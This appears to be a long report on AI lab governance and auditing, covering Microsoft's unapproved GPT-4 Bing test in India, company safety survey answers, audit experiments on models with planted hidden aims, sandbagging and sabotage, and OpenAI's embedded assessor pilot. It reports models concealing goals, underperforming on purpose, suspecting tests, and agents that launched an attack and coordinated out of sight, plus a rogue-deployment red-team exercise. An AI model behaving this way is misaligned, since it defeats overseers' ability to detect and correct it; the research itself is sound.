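In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some testers complained about its behaviour. After Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* described the complaints, Microsoft said that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

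Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation about GPT-4 in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval before the test. He said the board learned about the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

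Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in an August letter to Altman that Microsoft had first denied the test and then changed its account. They referred to the company's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

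Microsoft's admission makes the bypass fairly certain, since the company had little reason to confirm a breach that had not happened. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards is less certain. Kokotajlo was not describing meetings he had attended, and if reviewers approved the wider release, as Shaw said, that would explain why nobody stopped it.

OpenAI's own directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman did not tell them about the India test. In winter 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom probably took a side in the dispute that led to Altman's dismissal. If the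 joint board had sent the directors its decisions in writing, they could have immediately checked how many enhancements it had approved.

The joint board seems to have had no technical means of enforcing its decisions. According to an agency story in the Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that a few Microsoft teams had access to the weights and code of OpenAI's models. If one of these teams already had the weights in 2022, it could have run GPT-4 for Bing users without OpenAI's help. Microsoft had agreed to seek the board's approval, but such a team could have gone ahead without it.

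Microsoft could instead have set its servers to block customers' requests to any model that lacked a signed approval from the board. A manager in a hurry could still have asked an engineer to switch off the check, but that would have been a deliberate act, and the logs could have recorded it. An automatic alert could have notified the board of the test on the first day, so that it didn't have to find out from complaints.

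Such a lock would not help if the board approved everything. Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI's safety procedures more broadly, including this board, for rarely seeming to slow anything down. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a release. Microsoft's 2023 description referred to a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and a team might have convinced itself that a quiet trial in one country was neither. Google's framework makes an exception for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function first accepts the risk.

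Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a flowchart of its safety reviews, showing when each decision-maker could veto a release and when someone could overrule the veto. They also asked what threshold triggered the Deployment Safety Board's review and how the board reached its decisions. Any of the developers could publish such a chart without revealing much about its models.

### Meta and xAI

Meta calls its current safety rules the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had substantially implemented the framework. It named two technical safety teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for AI security. The first is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's models, so its testers probably share senior managers with the people whose work they test. Meta did not say who receives the teams' advice or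 who can reject it.

The institute's reviewers credited Meta with describing its risks in more detail than before, but recommended that it set up a way to audit its compliance with the framework. They considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta safety researcher thinking of objecting to a launch would probably pay more attention to such examples than to the written policy.

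At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the institute found no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a deployment decision. So if a tester found that Grok, the company's chatbot, had crossed a threshold, nobody would have to delay or restrict it. The institute also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

xAI had described a very small one a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, the company reported three people working on safety research and safeguards and one on product safety. It had a published framework that it was still putting into practice, but no written policy of telling the authorities if a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. It had also commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its model, according to another part of the same Future of Life Institute survey. These answers are old enough that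 the team may have changed considerably since.

More recently, Musk testified at the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman* that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has this risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, as *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reported. Musk may not have recognised the term, and the head of a company can leave such documents to others. But if he does not read them, it matters a great deal who at xAI does and whether that person can delay a launch.

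### What the companies disclosed in the surveys

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index answered its questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index does not cover Microsoft. Five companies also took part in the previous round, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). The table compares the 2026 answers most relevant to access and internal governance.

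| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far has the company implemented its safety framework? | Fully | Substantially | In progress | Substantially | None published |
| Did it release exactly the version it tested? | No, it made minor changes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Must it tell the authorities about a model that exceeds its own limit for unacceptable risk? | It "aims" to share information where this would help safety | No answer | No | No answer | Yes, a regulator |
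| What was the most access it gave outside testers before release? | Model with safety filters off | Model without safety training | Model without safety training | No answer | No outside tests |

Nobody has audited these answers, and some are more informative than others. "Fully implemented" is easy to claim for a framework as loosely worded as Google DeepMind's, which does not name the body responsible, so outsiders cannot check whether that body did its job. OpenAI's more modest answer does not mean that its safeguards are worse.

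Companies' admissions about their own testing are more useful. Google DeepMind disclosed that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and before release, and that the summary in the model card, its public report on the model, did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a safety team's approval covers the version it examined, and someone has to decide whether a later change is small enough to skip another test. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own staff were using the model.

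The answers may also be unreliable. OpenAI's column in the published table contains an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently because someone copied Google DeepMind's reply into the wrong place. Z.ai, a Chinese developer previously called Zhipu AI, said in summer 2025 that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it, but a year later it said that it had not published one. The company may have withdrawn a document or changed its view of what counts as a framework, but a basic audit would have caught the discrepancy.

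The institute bases its grades on public evidence as well as the survey. For governance and accountability, seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades cover factors such as a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, so they do not directly measure the independence of its safety team. In a separate category, on sharing information, companies can gain credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the overall grade partly reflects a company's willingness to cooperate and its policy views.

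The survey has detailed questions about whistleblowing, outside tests and emergency plans, but its questions on testing, internal deployment and safety practices do not cover who approves a launch. A company could answer all of them without revealing whether its safety team can object to a launch, who hears the objection, or how often objections have changed the decision.

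## Auditing experiments: what access to weights and training data changes

The developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey gave outside testers different degrees of access. Experiments with planted flaws offer some evidence on whether these differences matter. So far, access to training data and the ability to retrain a model seem to have helped most. Tools for reading a model's internal activity have had mixed results, and well-organised prompting has sometimes worked better.

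### Four teams and a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue an aim and keep it secret, then asked four teams to identify the aim.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits, all of which came from a single motive, a form of reward hacking. Someone who chats with such a model may notice a habit or two, but it is much harder to see that the habits have the same cause.

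*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team that failed had only black-box access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses), and contrasts it with a successful team that had the weights and the training data.

Anthropic explains that some interpretability tools, which help people make sense of a model's internal activity, let auditors win by tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data behind it. An auditor can do this in four steps:

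1. Look for an oddity, either in conversation or in the model's internal activity. In a later replay of the game, an AI agent saw internal signs that the model recommended bottled water too often.
2. Prompt the model to check that it really behaves this way.
3. Search the training data for passages on the subject. A search by meaning can find them even if they use different words.
4. Read the surrounding material. If it also covers chocolate and tips, the auditor can ask what connects them.

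A team with only an API can do most of the first two steps, but then has to guess the motive.

The result is suggestive, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. The teams' skills and tools may also have differed. Because the API-only team had neither the weights nor the training data, its failure does not show which of the two it needed more. The researchers had also planted the flaw through training data, so the data contained evidence of it. Anthropic points out that in a real case the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

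### Replaying the game with AI agents

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used them to repeat the investigation many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

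Each agent had the same access in both cases, so the improvement came from more computing power and better organisation. Access still mattered, since the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results. The agents also made mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

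In 2026, Anthropic removed access to the training data and tested a new white-box tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A score of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

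Agents with this tool found the hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other interpretability tools found it in less than 3%. Access to the weights was therefore of little use for this task until someone developed a better way to interpret them.

The same tool helped researchers trace a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A tester with only black-box access to those versions could have noticed the fault, but would probably not have found its cause.

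As with Mythos Preview, internal activity suggested that Claude often suspects a test without saying so. The tool's descriptions indicated this suspicion in 26% of problems on one popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm any finding by another method. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

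### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because one model with one flaw is a weak basis for general conclusions. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and hostility to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into four models, using a different method for each, and taught the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

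| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a simple black-box tool, such as making the model continue a text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and an automated version of such a tool, which tries many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", a white-box tool that adjusts activations to make the model more candid | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Other white-box tools did better. On one of the four groups of models, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest group they slightly lowered it, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points to the success rate the agent achieved by chatting.

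In one case, the agent found a model's hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts by chatting. A white-box tool that picks out concepts in the activations raised that to eight, but automated prompting raised it to 15 without deeper access.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best black-box methods made the model continue a sentence someone else had started, and let a small AI auditor guess the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box methods also helped in most settings, but less. In an earlier draft, the white-box methods had looked unrealistically good because the narrow training had left obvious traces in two of the three kinds of model. The researchers fixed this by mixing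 ordinary conversations into the training data. The way researchers plant a secret can therefore determine which tool finds it.

These two studies are good evidence against assuming that white-box tools will find more, but weaker evidence that a safety team could do without deep access. The auditors in both studies could not search the training data or retrain the model. Some of the "black-box" methods also need more access than a customer normally gets, such as the ability to make the model write the user's side of a conversation, which an internal team can easily arrange.

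The AuditBench results also depend on how well the agent used its tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used the tool. An experienced researcher might have learned much more with it.

### Retraining a model that underperforms

Safety teams also need to know whether a model is sandbagging, or hiding an ability. A model that does badly on a biology test might be harmless, or it might have knowledge that the test didn't reveal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could tell the difference. The project came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI.

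One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. A second group of three or four people had to identify those two. At first the second group could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations. Later it could also retrain the models.

| | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
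| Models judged correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Harmless models wrongly suspected | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Tossing a coin for each of the five models would have given two or three correct answers on average. After the first phase, the investigators were confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, and it was one of the sandbagging models. A white-box detector had correctly indicated deception in this model, but they did not trust the detector enough to rely on it.

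When the auditors retrained the same model on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply across several tests, and they raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, because they ran out of time to retrain it on the hacking test where it was underperforming. According to later analysis, that retraining would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

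Retraining is probably better for measuring what a model can do than for showing that it was sandbagging. Training on a single worked example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. A team deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can often accept this ambiguity, because its decision depends on the higher score.

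The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the same people worked on the same models in both phases and some of the improvement may have come from practice. In an easier trial game, black-box methods alone had caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours, with no false accusations, so how hard a model is to audit may matter as much as access.

### Can more data make up for less access?

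Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors and varied access, data and computing power separately. In one task, the auditor had to recognise lies by four openly available language models. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The auditor scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. If this holds for larger models, a developer could provide most of the benefit by sharing one layer's activations without sharing the weights.

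But the auditor was worse at recognising kinds of lies it had not trained on. With the most data and full access, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access lowered the score. Since a safety team rarely knows in advance how a model will deceive people, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

The other two tasks used small classifiers and gave opposite results. The auditor mostly needed more queries to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, because the outputs already contained the answer. However many queries the auditor made, outputs alone were useless for detecting a developer who secretly substituted the model's response to a different question, but internal activations helped a lot. An internal team can rule out this kind of substitution if it runs the weights itself, but not if it has to ask another department for results.

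### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues made the case for deeper access in January 2024, before any of these experiments. Their arguments have held up unevenly.

Nobody can try every possible input, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. AuditBench supports this, since ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour about two-thirds of the time. But the most effective improvement there was trying more inputs rather than examining the model's internals.

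They also argued that retraining can reveal dormant abilities, and that information about a model's development lets auditors trace a problem to its source. Experiments have supported these arguments best. Retraining exposed a sandbagging model that the investigators had been ready to approve, and training data explained both the planted aim in Claude Haiku 3.5 and the unplanned language switching in Opus 4.6.

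They also argue that a black-box tester can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter blocked it, anyone who steals the weights can get the answer. None of these experiments tests this point, but it follows from how the products work.

Casper and colleagues concluded that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, which is still true. They also recommended that auditors disclose their access and methods. That advice looks even better now, because "we found no hidden aim" means little unless readers know whether the auditors could search the training data. The newer results count against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from the paper, that a team with white-box tools will normally find more than a team without them.

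The paper had critics from the start. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, dismissed it as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* was more moderate. It treated black-box access as the necessary minimum, and noted that such access carries less risk and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in practice.

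### Security, time and expertise

A serious objection to deeper access is that someone who can see a model's activations and gradients (the calculations that show how to adjust its weights) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains this risk and suggests that outside evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

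Employees can also leak or lose what they have access to. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to whatever they need, but that giving more people access to the weights could contribute to catastrophic misuse. Casper and colleagues described a compromise that suits internal teams well, in which testers can run any analysis or retraining on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights. They say this permits every white-box technique they list except copying. In most cases, companies should therefore manage the security risk by prohibiting copying rather than by refusing access.

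A second objection is that access is of little use without time and skilled people. The sandbagging game supports this, since the investigators were allowed to run the experiment that would probably have caught the second model but did not get round to it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then judged all five models correctly within two hours.

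The agent's overall summary and average scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs, even though the saboteurs didn't try to hide, which made the test easy. Summaries of individual transcripts had almost always noted the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is a good reason to give a safety team, or a board committee's technical staff, the underlying transcripts as well as the report.

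### What an internal team should ask for

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. An internal team may therefore already have the weights and still lack something more useful. On the present evidence, a team that has to bargain for access should probably ask for these things first:

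- **Training data it can search by meaning.** This has the best record for explaining why a model misbehaves, in both planted and real cases.
- **Permission and computing power to retrain the model.** This is the most convincing way to find out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability.
- **Flexible prompting at a large scale.** It needs little secret information and did best in the largest comparison.
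- **The full transcripts of tests.** Automated summaries can leave out the most important ones.

Tools for reading activations rank lower for now, mainly because they produce many false leads. That could change quickly, as the jump from under 3% to 12% or more in the hidden-aim game shows. A team without access to activations also couldn't try the next such tool.

Several common claims about access remain untested. None of these experiments randomly assigned a large number of human teams to different levels of access. Researchers planted almost all the flaws through a short burst of extra training, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop gradually. The studies also did not measure the value of usage logs or incident reports, although Anthropic found its most worrying problems with Mythos Preview by monitoring how staff used the model.

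The experiments also ended with the auditors' findings. No auditor had to persuade a chief executive to delay a launch, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether better access changes decisions. A developer could test part of this by planting a flaw in a model that staff believe is about to go into internal use, then recording whether the safety team's warning reaches the person who can stop the rollout.

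## Outside assessors given staff-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders assess their models from inside the company, with about as much access as an employee. Someone in that position could see what a safety team sees without depending on the company for a salary or promotion. OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November, on much narrower terms than it had promised. Within three weeks, one of the four, Apollo Research, complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its access further.

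### The September pledges and the White House Accord

When the heads of AI companies called to pace the development of frontier models, their companies pledged to give outside assessors employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the first step was to bring in these "embedded evaluators", who work within the company. Apollo specialises in testing whether models scheme, or secretly work against their developers.

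Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on September 12, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, understood the commitment to be "ongoing". That would be a considerable promise, because an assessor on a short visit sees only what the company is doing at the time.

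It is unclear which kind of employee the companies had in mind. A safety researcher can presumably run unreleased models and ask colleagues about them informally, while a salesperson may never see any training data. Since the pledges covered training, evaluation and deployment, the natural comparison is a researcher who works in those areas.

OpenAI gave more detail on September 22 in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, internal deployment and release. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety cases, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also try to defeat the safeguards against misuse. In return, developers would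 get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

OpenAI presented the November pilot as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord but clearly fell short of the pledge. If he is right, the accord requires less than employee-like access.

The quality of these assessments matters more because OpenAI offers them as an alternative to public oversight. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that the company has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can stay safe by hosting outside organisations. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in this debate, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*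 that OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers had exposed the risks of self-policing.

### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

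Part of the argument is that a model can do damage during internal deployment, for instance by starting unauthorised copies of itself or corrupting its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent this, and people testing the successor might not know that its training had been tampered with.

Much of the danger also depends on the company rather than the model. The same weights are safer in a company whose monitors cover every use and whose staff react quickly to alarms. An assessor who receives only the model cannot check either. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack, and a tester could not have learned this by questioning the model.

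Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests. Records of training and staff use should also help, because they cover work that nobody set up to test the model's honesty.

The attack fits this argument well because OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible. Assessors who waited for a release candidate would never have received that model.

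OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which is somewhat better than a last-minute check. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside tests of scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. But OpenAI ran these tests before product releases, so they would not necessarily have covered a model it meant to keep for research.

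A bigger problem for Apollo's argument is that OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board and missed its significance. An assessor working beside them might have missed it too. Apollo's case therefore also assumes that specialists in deceptive models would have recognised the board as a danger and could have reported it to someone able to stop the evaluations. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from access alone. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

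### METR's frontier risk report

METR had already tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined what AI systems might be able to get away with inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes while it works). The companies also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then wrote a public version after the companies approved which private information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a launch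 was coming. This removes the usual deadline pressure, but it also means no decision has to wait for the result.

METR could test the models' abilities itself, so its conclusions about those abilities did not depend on what the companies told it. It had much less opportunity to verify their statements about monitoring and internal use. This is a serious limitation because companies can be wrong about their own practices, as Anthropic's correction to its pilot sabotage report suggested.

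METR's report covered February and March but came out on May 19, a week after OpenAI's agents had started using their message board. The study could not have covered that episode even with better access. Readers also cannot know what the companies declined to let METR disclose.

One part of the work came closer to staff-like access. A tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic and was told to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. Such an exercise can expose monitoring gaps that a questionnaire would miss because nobody at the company knows about them.

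That summer, two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went into OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. That is at most 18 working days between them for tens of thousands of messages and files, so they must have been selective. They stated in the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

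### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its pilot on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have different tasks.

| Assessor | What it is examining | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | For the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; relevant training data and records; monitoring systems; conversations with researchers |
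| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors may have missed | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's training and test attempts, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents |
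| Goodfire | Problems during training that show up in a model's internal activity | The internals of models, which it analyses on its own platform |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a focus on "subversion", which means attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on it. Apollo would test four claims:

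1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

A precise claim is easier to refute than a general assurance that a model is safe. But an assessor confined to a list of claims has less reason to look for dangers outside it, where functional safety engineers tend to find the worst gaps. METR's terms are more flexible, allowing it to set its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed resources, and to change direction as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would test its monitors.

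The shortest known assignment is a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, whose staff were due to start in early December. A fuller assessment was due to follow in early 2027, on terms still under discussion.

Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compared this to contract work and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may well find more faults than a formal auditor would, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

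### The rules on staff, interviews and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace on its premises. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also lets the company turn away critics, so it would help to know whether OpenAI rejects anyone and why.

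Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides. If the two disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that fails, approach the committee directly. Ordinary safety staff at OpenAI are not known to have such a clear written route to the committee.

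Rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's assessors. If another employee approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, NPR reported. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

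These rules provide some of the clarity the dismissed researchers had asked for, since an approved employee now knows that talking to Apollo is allowed. But a junior engineer with an unwelcome observation is unlikely to volunteer it if the company will hear about the conversation first. The attestation rule is better justified, because it prevents assessors from publishing office rumours as findings. It would be fairer if OpenAI had to give a reason for refusing.

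OpenAI's rules also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally stop people from moving directly between an assessor and the company it assesses. These rules matter in practice because the field is small. Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. An assessor could easily end up judging a former colleague's work, or hoping for a job on the team that produced it.

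### Publishing the limits of one's own access

Apollo insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects the conclusion and a reader's ability to judge it.

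Suppose Apollo asks for six months of records of staff use, receives two weeks' worth, and finds no attempts at subversion. Without the right to describe its access, it might have to report only that it "found no attempts during internal use", which sounds reassuring. If it can add that it saw less than a tenth of the records it requested, readers will notice the refusal, which gives the company a reason to provide more.

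Transluce has a similar arrangement and plans to list what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If several companies admit assessors, these records would let readers compare how much each company let its assessors see.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which leaves a large gap in its public report. The report could not include a warning about a model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. The committee would still see the warning, because Transluce will give it a complete, unredacted version. This protects against managers hiding a finding from the committee, but it doesn't help outsiders learn whether the committee acted on it.

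### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the chosen organisations were credible. He agreed, however, that it did not meet the pledge.

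The lack of Slack access probably matters more than it seems, because formal documents record what staff decided but not the worries they discussed beforehand. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor reading the formal record might have learned only that responders saw no need to stop an evaluation. The discussion behind that advice could have shown whether anyone disagreed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad argued that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims. There is a reasonable case for starting small, since a first attempt may reveal security problems that would be much worse with fifty assessors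 than with six, and an assessor with a specific question needs less access than one with an open-ended remit. None of these points explains why Altman promised employee-like access.

The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale said the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test.

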